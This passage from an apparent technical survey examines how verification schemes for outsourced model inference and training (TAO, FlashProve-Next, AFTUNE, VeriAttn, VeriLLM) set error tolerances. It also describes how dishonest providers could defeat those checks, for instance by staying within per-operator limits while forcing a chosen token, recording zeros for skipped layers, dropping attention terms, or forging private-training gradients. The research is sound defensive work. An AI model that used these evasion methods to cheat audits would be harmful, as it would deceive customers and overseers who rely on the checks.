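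Beuzeville and colleagues tested these bounds on networks with random weights and on two small networks trained to recognise clothing, but not on transformers. They ran the computation in FP32 and the reference in 64-bit arithmetic. When all the random weights and inputs were positive, the square-root bound followed the actual error almost exactly, which suggests that it can't be improved without assumptions about the data. On the trained networks it was rather pessimistic, and the version for weights that average zero came much closer to the actual error.

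A checker could rely on that closer version only if the assumption held for the model and inputs being checked. The checker can examine the weights in advance, but trained weights are not really independent random numbers. A model's maker can also choose weights that make rounding errors accumulate, as Szász and colleagues showed with their hidden triggers.

The output error is at most about the backward error times the network's condition number, which measures how strongly small relative changes in the weights and inputs affect the output. The condition number depends on the input and can be very large, so a small backward bound may still allow a large output error. In the clothing tests, the convolutional network had about a tenth of the other network's backward error but a similar output error, so its condition number was about ten times higher.

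Calculating the condition number requires the derivative of every output with respect to every weight, which would take an enormous amount of computation for a model with billions of weights. Testing the backward error directly is no easier. Beuzeville and colleagues note that finding its exact value for a classifier means finding the best possible adversarial attack on the network, so they use an approximation in their experiments. Their analysis is more useful for deciding where a network needs extra precision. Beuzeville and colleagues recommend higher precision where an activation function barely responds to its input, as tanh does for large values, because the bounds become large there.

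## What a dishonest provider can do within the tolerance

How much a loose limit matters depends on what a dishonest provider can gain while staying within it. In their analysis of incentives, Yao and colleagues distinguish cheap cheating from targeted cheating. In cheap cheating, the provider saves money by running a smaller model, storing the weights in fewer bits than agreed or skipping part of the work, and doesn't much care which answer comes out as long as the customer accepts it. These shortcuts usually change a large share of the numbers in the network.

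In targeted cheating, the provider tries to produce one particular answer, such as a different label for an image or an advertisement matched to the wrong readers. This takes more work than running the model honestly, because the provider also has to find a change that produces that answer. But the change can be very small, and the provider can spread it over many operators so that each one stays within its limit. A tolerance that stops other kinds of cheating may therefore fail to stop this one.

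### TAO's attempts to change an answer

Yao and colleagues simulated targeted attacks on three models. BERT-large sorted encyclopedia entries by topic, ResNet-152 labelled photographs, and Qwen3-8B predicted the next token of a web text from its first tenth. The simulated provider knew the weights, the input and the error limit for each operator. It could alter intermediate results within those limits, but could not change the weights or the network's structure. An attack succeeded if a target chosen in advance became the model's top choice.

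They sorted the possible targets into five groups by how far their logits were below the highest logit. A logit is the score a model gives an option before the softmax, and an option whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. For each model, they tested one target from each group per input, using 500 inputs (2,500 targets) for the derived bounds and 250 inputs (1,250 targets) for the learned caps.

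The first figure in the table is the highest success rate in any of the five groups. The second is the average share of the gap that failed attacks closed in the group where they came closest to succeeding.

| Limit on each operator | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic bound | 58.6%; 94% | 0%; 34% | 12.6%; 98% |
| Probabilistic bound | 0%; 9% | 0%; 7% | 2.4%; 40% |
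| Learned caps, α = 1 | 0%; 0.3% | 0%; 4% | 0%; 4% |
| Learned caps, α = 2 | 0%; 0.5% | 0%; 8% | 0%; 8% |
| Learned caps, α = 3 | 0%; 0.8% | 0%; 12% | 0%; 11% |

Deterministic bounds gave the two transformers little protection. On BERT-large, the attacks succeeded 58.6% of the time in the closest group and 14.6% of the time in the farthest. They succeeded less often on Qwen3-8B, but the danger is greater than the success rates indicate, because the failed attacks closed between 89% and 98% of the gap in every group.

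The probabilistic bounds stopped every attack on BERT-large but not on Qwen3-8B, where 2.4% of attacks succeeded in each of the two closest groups. When Yao and colleagues halved these bounds, fewer than 1% of attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded, but failed attacks in the closest group still made an average of 5.9 logits of progress, down from 7.3.

No attack succeeded under the learned caps, but on ResNet-152 the caps were looser than the probabilistic bound. Failed attacks in the closest group gained 0.50 logits under the probabilistic bound, 0.62 under learned caps with α = 2, and 0.94 with α = 3. ResNet-152 is the model whose derived bounds were already close to honest error, so multiplying the measured error by two or three gave the attacker more room than the bound did.

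Attack success rates stay at zero as the safety factor α rises from 1 to 3, but the attacker's progress grows almost in proportion to α. On Qwen3-8B, failed attacks in the closest group gained 0.77 logits at α = 1, 1.45 at α = 2 and 2.05 at α = 3. The last gain was only about 11% of the gap. If progress kept growing at this rate, closing the whole gap would take an α of about 27, so a factor of three looks safe against targets like these.

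### How much a success rate of zero proves

If none of 1,250 independent trials succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.24%, at 95% confidence. But these trials were not fully independent, because each input supplied five of the targets. Counting only the 250 inputs raises the limit to 1.2%. Either rate could matter to a provider that handles a million requests a day and can choose which ones to attack.

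The choice of target tokens is a bigger limitation. Qwen3-8B chooses among about 150,000 tokens, so even the group closest to the top token contains about 30,000. A token picked at random from that group was on average about 18 logits below the top token, which makes it tens of millions of times less probable. Someone who wants to change an answer rarely needs such an unlikely token. Replacing "approve" with "decline", or one brand with another, may require only a token to which the model already assigned a reasonable probability.

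A gain of 2.05 logits is enough to promote any token at least 13% as probable as the leading token. At α = 1, the gain of 0.77 logits would promote a token at least 46% as probable. Under the probabilistic bound, a gain of 7.3 logits would promote a token only 1/1,500 as probable. These are rough calculations from the reported averages, and they assume that an attacker can move plausible tokens about as far as improbable ones. Yao and colleagues do not report testing this assumption, but at α = 3 the average progress was similar in all five groups, from 2.05 to 2.26 logits.

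The results are therefore good evidence that learned caps prevent a provider from forcing an arbitrary answer, but much weaker evidence that they prevent a provider from changing the answer when the model's top candidates had similar scores.

TAO proposes resolving near-ties with a tie-break rule committed in advance. The rule could, for example, take the first candidate in alphabetical order or use a hash of public data to choose. It also needs a cut-off for how close two candidates must be to count as nearly tied. If the cut-off covered every gap that a provider could close at α = 3, the rule might have to override the model's preference whenever two tokens were within about two logits of each other, which would often select the worse token. A smaller cut-off would let a provider manipulate some of those gaps. Whatever the cut-off, a provider could also try to push a gap from one side of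 it to the other.

A stronger attack may also exist, since Yao and colleagues tried only one method against each kind of limit. But their simulated provider had some advantages over a real one. The attack on the learned caps only had to stay within the caps on absolute error, whereas TAO's acceptance rule also limits relative error. For a real provider, ordinary differences between its GPU and the checker's would also use up part of the permitted error.

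### Why the result may not carry over to bf16

All of TAO's attack tests ran in FP32. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also tested bf16 and reached a less reassuring result. It presents AFTUNE, a system that audits inference and fine-tuning for customers who cannot see the model's weights. The provider records the activations passed between blocks of layers and commits to their hashes. A trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor that the provider cannot tamper with, later re-runs the blocks the customer selects.

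AFTUNE accepts a block if the relative $L_2$ error is below a threshold. If $\hat{y}$ is the recorded output and $y$ the recomputed one, this error is

$$\frac{\lVert \hat{y} - y \rVert_2}{\lVert y \rVert_2},$$

the length of the difference divided by the length of the reference. Jin and colleagues measured how large it gets in honest runs. They then looked for the size of change at a block boundary that would alter the model's output, either to any wrong answer or to a chosen one.

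In bf16, the harmful changes in many configurations were at most slightly larger than honest error, so any threshold that caught them would also reject a lot of honest work. FP32 reduced honest error by three to four orders of magnitude, to well below the smallest harmful change in every configuration tested. FP64 widened the gap further than a checker would need.

The smallest harmful changes were mostly in the later layers, where a change passes through little of the network before reaching the output. Larger blocks let more error build up in honest runs before each comparison, but they gave the attacker fewer places to intervene, and the smallest harmful change grew.

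AFTUNE's test differs from TAO's in more than precision. It compares the output of several layers at once and reduces the comparison to a single number, whereas TAO applies its percentile caps to one operator at a time. Such caps might still work in bf16, where honest runs of a single operator often match in nearly every element, but neither group tested this. AFTUNE's result doesn't rule out every tolerance in bf16, though it is a strong reason not to assume that TAO's success in FP32 will carry over.

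Jin and colleagues note that the bf16 attack would be hard to carry out on a live service, because the provider would have to find a harmful change while the customer waits for the answer. They call this a practical obstacle and not a guarantee. The obstacle would be much smaller for overnight batch jobs, or for prompts the provider can predict.

They recommend FP32 as the minimum precision for verified inference, noting that standard GPUs support it. But bf16 on tensor cores is much faster, so every customer would pay for slower computation to prevent an attack that few providers may have a reason to attempt.

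Tampering with the weights during fine-tuning is easier to recognise. Jin and colleagues tested backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and targeted changes to a model's behaviour. Even in bf16, a successful attack had to change the weights by orders of magnitude more than honest recomputation did.

The harder problem is checking a block that shows the cheating. If a provider fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B alters 10% of the weights at a single step, auditing half of the blocks has a 50% chance of finding the change, or 75% if the blocks are smaller. Skipping half of the training steps leaves evidence almost everywhere, so auditing 5% of the blocks has a 99.3% chance of catching it.

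### Cheats that save money

Yao and colleagues expect model swaps and undeclared quantization to fall far outside even the derived bounds. Song's measurements support this, at least for one small model, Qwen3-0.6B. Song simulated several dishonest providers, using six prompts and 48 generated tokens for each. Each provider ran a less demanding computation and presented the records as if they came from the agreed model.

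The table shows what share of the computational work failed Song's test and how far the typical failing block exceeded its permitted error.

| Cheat | Failed, checking each operator | Failed, checking only between layers | Error as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, smaller model | 82% | 100% | 1,380–41,962 |
| Weights in 4 bits | 68% | 76% | 293–2,126 |
| Weights in FP8 | 68% | 3% | 55–312 |
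| Weights and activations in FP8 | 68% | 38% | 75–438 |
| Simplified weight matrices | 68% | 76% | 806–23,141 |
| Attention to the last 16 tokens only | 8% | 0% | 13,630 |

Checking operator by operator flagged every quantized matrix product, and these products made up 68% of the computation. Even FP8 weights, the mildest cheat, typically produced errors at least 55 times the limit. Checking only between layers would have missed almost all of the quantization. Derived limits can therefore expose quantization if the checker applies them to single operators, even when they are far too loose to stop a targeted attack.

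These tests have some gaps. Song imitated FP8 by rounding numbers to 8 bits and converting them back, instead of using real FP8 hardware. The tests also leave out the more careful methods that engineers use to quantize weights with little loss of quality, and quantization of the KV cache, which DiFR found harder to detect than 4-bit weights.

A provider can also pass most of the checks without making any rounding errors. Song simulated a provider that skipped every second layer, which saved 38% of the computation. It recorded zeros as the inputs to the skipped matrix products, so the products were also zero and exactly right. The only steps that failed were the normalizations that should have produced those inputs, and they made up 0.011% of the computation. An audit that samples steps in proportion to the computation they require would almost never select them.

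Skipping half of the layers ruins the answers, so this was a test of the accounting, not a realistic cheat. Song's remedy is to judge each sampled block together with connected steps up to three steps away. By that measure, at least 97% of the computation failed for every cheat tested.

A dishonest provider could still cheat by zeroing out its data on the earlier text from an early layer onwards, which would make the later layers consistent with one another. Song estimates that doing this from the sixth of 80 layers would avoid 92% of the computation on that text, while the share of computation that fails the checks might stay near 4%. Song did not measure the effect on the answers. FlashProve-Next excludes this attack from its guarantees because the attack would make sense only as a way to defeat the checks.

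By default, a response can also pass with just under half of its cost-weighted computation outside the limits, or with just under half of its tokens chosen improperly. Song defends this by arguing that realistic cheats affect large parts of a response. Sending a request to a cheaper model makes nearly all of its computation fail, and mixing two models within one response requires keeping both in memory. The threshold can be lowered to 10%, but this would increase the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and make the proof about 6.6 times as much work.

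### Attention terms that rounding can hide

A dishonest provider can save money by leaving out the smallest terms in the attention computation, while staying within the error limit for each operator. To produce a token, a language model gives a weight to every earlier token, and in a long text most of these weights are close to zero. Omitting the terms with the smallest weights changes the result by less than rounding might.

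Song estimated how much computation a provider could avoid this way by running Qwen3-4B on Isaac Newton's *Opticks* and part of the Python standard library. The simulated provider was idealized because it knew the true attention weights in advance. It dropped the smallest terms as long as the change in the output stayed within half the certified limit.

| Text length in tokens | Attention's share of computation | Computation saved | Saved if the softmax total is also recorded |
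|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 25% | 12–15% | 6–8% |
| 16,384 | 57% | 34–40% | 19–24% |
| 32,768 | 73% | 52–55% | 33–37% |

At 4,096 tokens, the provider could skip between half and three fifths of the attention work, and at 32,768 tokens about three quarters. The last column shows how much it could skip if it also had to record the logarithm of the softmax denominator. Leaving out terms lowers the denominator, so the checker has a second number to test, and the amount of work the provider could skip falls by a third to a half.

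A real provider would save less, because it would have to predict which terms are negligible without calculating them all. Song didn't measure how accurately a provider could predict this. A provider could save more by also dropping terms while processing the prompt, which the figures don't include.

Song thinks a tolerance that accepts honest rounding at the precision used to store attention probabilities must also accept omissions that have the same effect. Song treats this as a limit of the approach, not a flaw to fix. FlashProve-Next would therefore require a published figure for how much such omissions could save at each text length.

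That seems a reasonable compromise for customers who care mainly about the answer, since no single attention output changes by more than rounding could change it. Customers who pay for a full computation would still be overcharged. Learned caps might catch some of the omissions, because a provider whose errors reached half the limit on most elements would raise the median error well above its usual level. Neither Song nor Yao and colleagues tested this.

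### Small changes that add up

A provider that stays within each limit may still do harm if its changes reinforce one another. Yao and colleagues found that the differences between GPUs did not grow with depth, and they conclude that small errors don't naturally build up.

That evidence covers only honest errors, which point in varying directions, whereas an attacker can choose errors that all push the same way. The attack tests are more informative because the simulated provider could coordinate its changes across operators. Under the learned caps at α = 3, the average gain from its failed attempts on Qwen3-8B was at most 2.26 logits in any group.

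Small changes have much more time to accumulate in training, because each of thousands of steps starts from the result of the previous one. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies training with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a model. This method caps the size of each example's gradient (the change to the weights computed from that example) and then adds noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company has a reason to cheat.

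In the design by Ge and colleagues, an untrusted GPU computes the gradients, while a trusted execution environment (TEE) adds the noise and updates the model. The TEE also recomputes the gradients for about a tenth of the steps, and decides whether to check a step only after the GPU has committed to its result. Ge and colleagues argue that a dishonest GPU can exploit any tolerance allowed for differences between honest computations, and that without a running count, its small deliberate deviations could add up indefinitely.

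A single threshold would also suit honest GPUs badly. Their differences are usually tiny, but now and then one is more than ten times larger, typically because an example's gradient was close to the size cap. The TEE therefore handles each checked step in one of three ways:

- If the difference is small, it accepts the step but adds the difference to a running total. The run ends if the total passes a set limit.
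- If the difference is larger, it recomputes the step in FP64. A result close enough to this more exact reference passes, but the run can use only a fixed number of these exceptions.
- If the result is still too far away, the run ends at once.

Ge and colleagues use these rules to derive a budget for all the tolerated deviations in a run, including those at unchecked steps. The budget is measured in units of the size cap, which is the largest gradient that the GPU can submit in one step. It is 5.48 units for the language model RoBERTa, 9.50 for GPT-2 and 2.51 for an image classifier. In each case, the chance that a run exceeds its budget and still passes is at most 5%. By comparison, a fixed tolerance of 0.01 units per step, with no running total, would allow 100 units over 10,000 steps.

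Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the budget does not determine how much a given deviation would change the model, but their experiments give some idea. They replaced 50 entire steps, more than five times the largest budget, with forged gradients meant to recover the accuracy lost to the noise. The score rose by less than one point on five of six tasks and by about 2.3 points on the sixth.

The image classifier was more vulnerable with a weaker privacy setting, where 120 forged steps raised its accuracy from 72% to as much as 85%. An attack designed to expose one person's data could be much worse than these attacks on accuracy. In the worst case, the paper's theorem allows forged steps to multiply the privacy loss by a factor in the hundreds, but the paper does not test such an attack.

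A cumulative budget works best against a provider that keeps shifting results in the same direction. It would protect a customer less if they were worried about a single answer, because a small change to one response might use only a tiny part of the budget.

In *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) present VeriAttn, a system in which an untrusted GPU computes a language model's attention and a trusted execution environment (TEE) checks the results. The tolerance is twice the largest discrepancy seen in honest runs. They treat any discrepancy within this tolerance as normal floating-point variation, on the grounds that language models often tolerate small losses of precision, and they set no cumulative error budget.

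To save time, the TEE checks some results by comparing random combinations of them, so an error near the tolerance has some chance of passing. According to the paper's formula for matrix products, an error half the size of the tolerance could pass ten independent checks up to 63% of the time. The figure falls to about 2% for an error equal to the tolerance and to less than 0.01% for one twice as large.

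VeriAttn caught all 1,000 faults injected into each of its four checks. But the faults changed random elements by at least 0.01 each, so they reveal little about errors a provider chooses to fit within the tolerance. In a separate test of output quality, VeriAttn selected the same tokens as ordinary inference, and no logit differed by more than about 0.003. That test used an honest GPU, so it doesn't show how much the output could change if a dishonest provider shifted values in the same direction at every layer and every token. VeriAttn would treat these shifts as noise as long as each one stayed within the tolerance.

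## How often honest work is rejected

Tight caps are useful only if honest providers can stay within them. Yao and colleagues ran the full TAO pipeline on 1,000 honest inputs for each of three models, BERT-large, ResNet-152 and Qwen3-8B, and it raised no disputes.

### What zero disputes can show

As with the failed attacks, a count of zero still leaves room for a small failure rate. If honest runs fail at a rate $f$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-f)^n$. For 1,000 runs, this chance drops below 5% once $f$ is above 0.3%. The result therefore supports a false-rejection rate below about 0.3% for each model, at 95% confidence. (Dividing three by the number of runs gives nearly the same figure.)

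A false-rejection rate of 0.3% would still matter to a large provider. If checkers re-ran 10,000 of its answers a day, it could face 30 unjustified disputes a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million honest runs without a rejection.

The limit also holds only for inputs and devices like those in the test. The Qwen3-8B test used ordinary web text, so its result is weak evidence about computer code or very long conversations.

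It is also unclear how many of the caps the test checked. A TAO challenger opens a dispute when the final output differs too much from its own, so a run without a dispute may show only that the final output was within its caps. The reported rate doesn't show how often an honest run exceeds a cap at an intermediate operator, and a challenger trying to fault an honest provider could search every operator for such a case.

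It is unclear how loose the caps were, because the paper uses α both for the built-in safety factor, which is always 3, and for a scaling factor in the experiments, which is 1, 2 or 3. If the scaling factor replaces the safety factor, the honest runs at α = 1 passed with no safety margin. If it multiplies the safety factor, the caps were three times the largest calibration errors at α = 1 and nine times at α = 3. The attack results would then also apply to caps three times as loose, which would make them more impressive.

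The text doesn't make clear whether the scaling is applied on top of the factor of three or is the same factor. It defines the attacker's limits using caps that already include the factor of three, which suggests that the scaling is applied on top. But it uses the same symbol for both, with 3 as the highest value tested, which suggests that they are the same quantity. Either way, one of the tested settings matches the caps that TAO uses, so the 0.3% limit applies to them.

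A rough calculation, not in the paper, suggests that the caps include an extra safety margin. Suppose a cap is the largest of the 300 calibration errors, and 1,000 new errors come from the same distribution. The probability that the largest of all 1,300 errors is among the original 300, so that no new error exceeds the cap, is 300/1,300, or 23%. The probability that this happens for one such cap in each of the three models is about 1%. Zero disputes would therefore be surprising without a safety margin, unless the test used GPUs that differ less than most.

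### What 50 calibration inputs can promise

Suppose that a cap is the largest error in $n$ calibration runs, with no safety factor. If some value is high enough for only a share $p$ of all inputs, the chance that all $n$ calibration errors fall below it is $p^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the share of future inputs that the cap covers with 95% confidence:

$$p = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

With TAO's 50 inputs, we can be 95% confident that the cap covers at least 94.2% of future inputs, so as many as one in 17 could exceed it. At the same confidence, covering 99% of inputs takes 299 calibration runs, and covering 99.9% takes 2,995. TAO makes 300 comparisons for each operator, but the six comparisons for one input are not independent, because a prompt that causes large rounding errors on one pair of GPUs will often do so on the others.

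These figures are for a single cap. The models that Yao and colleagues tested have between 1,000 and 5,000 operators, each with 44 caps, for a total of 44,000 to 220,000 caps per model. To keep the overall false-rejection rate at 0.1% by limiting each cap's rate separately, each of 44,000 caps could reject honest work on only one input in 44 million. Calibrating a cap that precisely would take more than 100 million inputs.

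That calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes that no two caps fail on the same input. In practice, errors are correlated, because the caps within an operator describe the same list of errors and a difficult input can raise the errors of many operators at once. If every input exceeded either all the caps or none, a model with 5,000 operators would reject honest work no more often than a model with one. A new input's error exceeds the largest error from 50 earlier inputs about 2% of the time on average, so without a safety factor the overall rejection rate could be anywhere from about 2% to nearly 100%.

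Keeping honest rejections rare therefore depends largely on the safety factor. How much it helps depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger, and 50 inputs are too few to show this. The table shows roughly how tripling a cap would change the rejection rate if 2% of inputs exceeded the original cap.

| How the chance of a large error falls | Share of inputs above the tripled cap |
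|---|---|
| As in a normal distribution | About 3 in a trillion |
| With the cube of the error's size | 0.07% |
| With the square of its size | 0.2% |
| In proportion to its size | 0.7% |

In the first case, even 220,000 caps would almost never reject an honest run. In the last case, a single cap would probably reject at least one of a few hundred honest runs.

Doubling the cap on the largest relative error may only halve the chance that honest work exceeds it, because that error depends on elements near zero. If values near zero are spread fairly evenly, about half as many elements fall within half the distance of zero. Each doubling of the cap then halves the chance of exceeding it, until the small constant that TAO adds to the denominator starts to limit the relative error.

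A checker could avoid counting caps by testing whole runs. It would set the caps from one group of inputs, run a second group, and record the highest ratio of any error to its cap in each run. If the second group had 2,995 inputs, multiplying every cap by the largest recorded ratio would cover 99.9% of future runs, at 95% confidence. This works however many operators the model has and however strongly their errors are correlated, but the inputs must be independent and typical of future requests. TAO's test of 1,000 honest runs is similar, but TAO reports only whether each run passed, not by how much.

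The second group of runs has to be new. In their work on private training, Ge and colleagues report how often honest runs would end early, but most of these rates come from the same runs that set their thresholds. They describe those rates as checks on the calibration, not as estimates for future runs. Only one of their estimates comes from data they held back.

A smaller safety margin can cause more false alarms. *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (2026) sets each tolerance at 1.5 times the 95th percentile of the errors from a correct kernel, whereas TAO uses three times the maximum error. In tests on an RTX 3060, the paper's tolerances caught 82.4% of the results from faulty kernels, 9.3 percentage points more than the existing tolerances did. But they also flagged 20 of 1,882 correct results (1.1%), while the existing tolerances flagged none.

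### A measured trade-off

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how false rejections and missed attacks change with a checker's thresholds. In the VeriLLM network, some participants run parts of a language model and others re-run those parts to check them. The checkers compare hidden states, the values that one part of the model passes to the next.

Like TOPLOC, VeriLLM looks at each number's exponent and mantissa (its remaining digits) separately. Its main measure, $P_e$, is the share of hidden-state elements whose exponent differs from the reference. A small error can change the exponent. For example, 0.999 and 1.001 have different exponents because they lie on either side of 1, which is a power of two.

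The checker accepts a result if $P_e$ is below 5% and three other conditions hold:

- The average difference is between −0.01 and 0.01.
- Where the exponents match, more than 80% of the mantissas differ only slightly.
- Where the exponents differ, more than 75% of the mantissas differ a lot.

The last condition follows from the example. Written with powers of two, 0.999 is $1.998 \times 2^{-1}$ and 1.001 is $1.001 \times 2^0$, so a harmless mismatch in exponents comes with two very different mantissas.

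The next table shows the results when Wang and colleagues changed only the cap on $P_e$. The attacks include quantized models and checkers that skip their own work.

| Cap on $P_e$ | Honest work rejected | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.2% | 0.03% |
| 3% | 2.3% | 0.08% |
| 5% (selected) | 1.9% | 0.15% |
| 8% | 1.5% | 0.28% |
| 10% | 1.4% | 0.41% |

Relaxing the cap on $P_e$ from 2% to 3% more than halves the false rejections and lets through only another 0.05% of attacks. But relaxing it from 5% to 10% reduces false rejections by only half a percentage point and nearly triples missed attacks. Many of the remaining false rejections probably come from the other three conditions, which changing the cap does not affect.

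A false-rejection rate of 1.9% is high for a system that penalises providers. An honest provider that went through 100 independent checks would have an 85% chance of failing at least one. Wang and colleagues, who measured the 1.9% rate, give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable rate in their summary of the protocol's guarantees.

Mixed hardware probably explains part of the difference from TAO, which would have had about 19 disputes per model at this rate. TAO's calibration used four types of Nvidia GPU, while VeriLLM's honest runs included comparisons between different platforms. In one comparison of an Apple M4 with an Nvidia RTX 5090, the exponents differed in 2.9% to 4.7% of elements (3 of 64, 9 of 256, and 30 of 1,024). For a quantized model, they differed in 16% to 19%. The 5% cap separates the quantized model from the honest runs, but it is only just above the highest honest result.

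Small samples make the test less reliable. Only two of the three mismatches in the 64-element sample had large mantissa differences. That is 67%, so this honest result fails the rule that requires more than 75%. If only one exponent differs, the share must be either 0% or 100%.

Some of the published figures also conflict with the stated rules. When Wang and colleagues raised the required share of small mantissa differences from 50% to 90%, false rejections fell from 3.0% to 1.3% and missed attacks rose from 0.07% to 0.42%. A stricter requirement cannot reject fewer of the same results, so either the rule or the table must be wrong. The results for the other mantissa condition have the same problem. The results for $P_e$ move in the expected direction, but it would be unwise to rely on their exact values, especially as the analysis does not give the number of runs.

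Some designers of hardware-fault checks avoid this trade-off by basing the threshold on how much error a model can tolerate. *Calibrating the Checksum* describes one such check, which allows accuracy to fall by 0.5%. But it was designed for integer hardware, where honest computation has no rounding error. In floating point, the threshold also has to be high enough that rounding error on fault-free hardware rarely exceeds it.

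### New hardware and software

A false-rejection rate applies only to the configurations used in the honest runs. Yao and colleagues call this a minor limitation because the model's owner can update the caps if a new GPU, kernel or library causes a dispute over honest work.

Updating the caps may not help the provider in that dispute, because the caps are part of the model's commitment and cannot change until the dispute is over. Each committee member re-runs the disputed operator on its own hardware. If the committee's GPUs and those used to learn the caps are all older, the first provider to use a new GPU could lose the vote despite having done nothing wrong.

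Somebody also has to decide whether the drift is harmless, because a provider that quantized the model could blame the extra error on a new library. Before widening the caps, the model's owner would need to reproduce the result with the agreed weights on the same GPU and software.

Each new type of GPU also makes the caps looser or leaves them unchanged, because each cap is based on the largest error across all pairs. One unusual device can therefore widen the acceptance region for everyone. Going from four types to eight would raise the number of pairs from six to 28. Separate caps for each configuration would solve this, and TAO's commitments already record the device type, kernel versions and number formats. But a dishonest provider could then claim to use whichever permitted device had the loosest caps.

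Ge and colleagues set more specific rules for their system, in which a trusted processor checks a GPU's training steps. They require recalibration for any new GPU family and any change to the trusted processor's reference software. If only the GPU's training software changes, they first collect new honest runs and recalibrate if the errors fall outside the earlier range. They fix every threshold before training starts so that nobody can loosen one during a run.

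Wang and colleagues also expect that a wider range of hardware, or a mixture of number formats, will require thresholds that adapt to it.

### Inputs chosen to make honest work fail

Even if honest work is rarely rejected on ordinary prompts, an attacker could choose prompts that make rejection likely. Challengers in TAO may be dishonest, and the same person could send a request and then challenge the answer. Since the weights and caps are public, an attacker could privately run prompts on two types of GPU and submit only one for which the difference between the results exceeded a cap. If one prompt in 100,000 exceeded a cap, finding it would take about 100,000 attempts on average. An honest provider using one of those GPU types would then probably fail the test, since identical settings usually reproduce the same roundings.

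An attacker might be able to search faster by looking for outputs whose products nearly cancel, the case Song uses to argue against fixed tolerances. A prompt gives an attacker only indirect control over the numbers inside the network, so such outputs may still be hard to find. Yao and colleagues did not test this, because only the provider was dishonest in their attack experiments.

The model's owner could run the same search during calibration and include the worst prompts. That would raise the caps, so larger errors from dishonest providers would also pass. A worst-case bound avoids this trade-off, because no prompt can push an honest provider's error past it if the hardware and software behave as the derivation assumes.

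### When a derived bound rejects honest work

Song's completeness theorem rules out numerical rejections only if every kernel keeps to its rounding contract. Real kernels can break that contract, so Song tested whether they do. None of the 392,928 blocks from Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B exceeded its limit. For these runs, Song set the software to keep the partial totals of long sums in FP32. Later tests of five models on a newer Nvidia GPU found no violations in 1.85 million blocks from matrix multiplications and expert layers, or in 1.96 million rows from other operations.

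The 392,928 blocks are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they came from only 24 runs, twelve prompts on each model. If the blocks were independent, they would support a violation rate below about 8 in a million. If we count runs instead of blocks, the share of responses with at least one violation could be as high as 12%, at 95% confidence. Song's target is at most one failed proof in about a million responses, which no test of this size could confirm. Song acknowledges that the tests support the contract but cannot prove it for every input. The argument for a rate much lower than 12% rests on the derivation.

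With PyTorch's default settings, the same two models produced errors above the limit. The default allows Nvidia's matrix library to store partial totals in bf16 when it splits a long sum. On Qwen3-0.6B, 2,268 of 3,024 rows from two of the model's matrix multiplications failed, with errors up to 31 times the limit. On Llama-3.2-1B, all 1,728 rows from one multiplication failed, as did 1,440 of 1,728 rows from two others, with errors up to 39 times the limit. These failures occurred only while the models were processing prompts, not while they were generating new tokens.

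A provider in this position would have the right weights, the agreed number format and a standard library, but could still fail because of a default it might not know about. Song's remedy is to require FP32 partial totals. In a test of Qwen3-0.6B on the serving program vLLM, using FP32 for both these totals and the next-token scores reduced throughput by 1.2% for a single request and 2.7% for 32 requests at once. This slowdown is small compared with those from making different GPUs round alike. It excludes the overhead of recording the data needed for a proof, which was a further 1% to 13% in tests of Qwen3-4B.

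FlashProve-Next does not let a provider loosen its contract after a failure. If a live request fails for numerical reasons, the provider must disclose the incident, then withdraw the configuration or fix it through a public update. It must also declare any kernel the contract doesn't cover before using it. These rules stop a provider from excusing cheating by widening its limits afterwards, but they also make honest providers responsible for finding problems in advance.

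Song also had to correct one of the limits. SiLU is a function that many language models apply to each element, and PyTorch computes it as

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

When $x$ is below about −88.7, the exponential is too large for FP32 and the computed result is exactly zero, while the true result is tiny but nonzero. The contract originally allowed an absolute error of $2^{-126}$. An honest run exceeded this by a factor of five, so Song raised the limit to $2^{-120}$.

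That correction should cover every input of this kind. The missing value is largest just below −88.7, where it is about $2.6 \times 10^{-37}$, while the new limit is about $7.5 \times 10^{-37}$. (This check is not in the paper.) Raising a learned cap after a similar case would give no such assurance, because the next unusual input might produce a larger error. Still, only a real run revealed the mistake, and Song has not yet tested the kernels with inputs designed to break them.

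Yao and colleagues report false-rejection rates for TAO's learned caps but not for its derived bounds. The omission matters little for the two transformers, whose bounds are far above the observed errors. An honest provider might have much less margin on ResNet-152, though probably more than the measurements suggest, because the measured errors include inherited error.

A bf16 version of TAO would also need different assumptions, because tensor cores don't always round to the nearest number. Badash and colleagues found that the tensor cores in Nvidia's Ampere GPUs cut off surplus digits when they add products. The largest possible error from cutting off digits is twice that from rounding to nearest. When all the products are positive, cutting off digits also always makes the total too small, which violates the assumption in probabilistic bounds that errors average zero. TAO's experiments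 avoid the problem by using FP32 without tensor cores.

The details vary from chip to chip. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) lists how eleven GPUs align products, how precisely they store totals and how they round the final result. On the V100, two sums with apparently identical products gave $2.25 + 2^{-22}$ and 2.25, because the chip doesn't always normalize products (shift them into standard form) before adding them. The paper's tests no longer need manual changes for each new GPU and format, so accurate contracts for new chips should be easier to write. But a contract written this way depends partly on measurements, much as a learned threshold does.

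## Using both criteria, and setting penalties when each can err

Yao and colleagues combine the two criteria in TAO. The worst-case rounding bound settles clear cases without a vote, and a committee can apply the tighter learned error thresholds to the rest.

### Two routes to a verdict

By the time a dispute narrows to a single operator, earlier commitments have fixed that operator's inputs. The challenger recomputes the output, compares each element's error with the bound, and chooses how to proceed.

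Suppose the operator is a matrix multiplication in which each output element is a sum of 4,096 products of size about 1. TAO's probabilistic bound allows an error of about 0.06 per element, while honest runs typically differ by about 0.0001. Suppose also that the learned cap on the median error is 0.0003.

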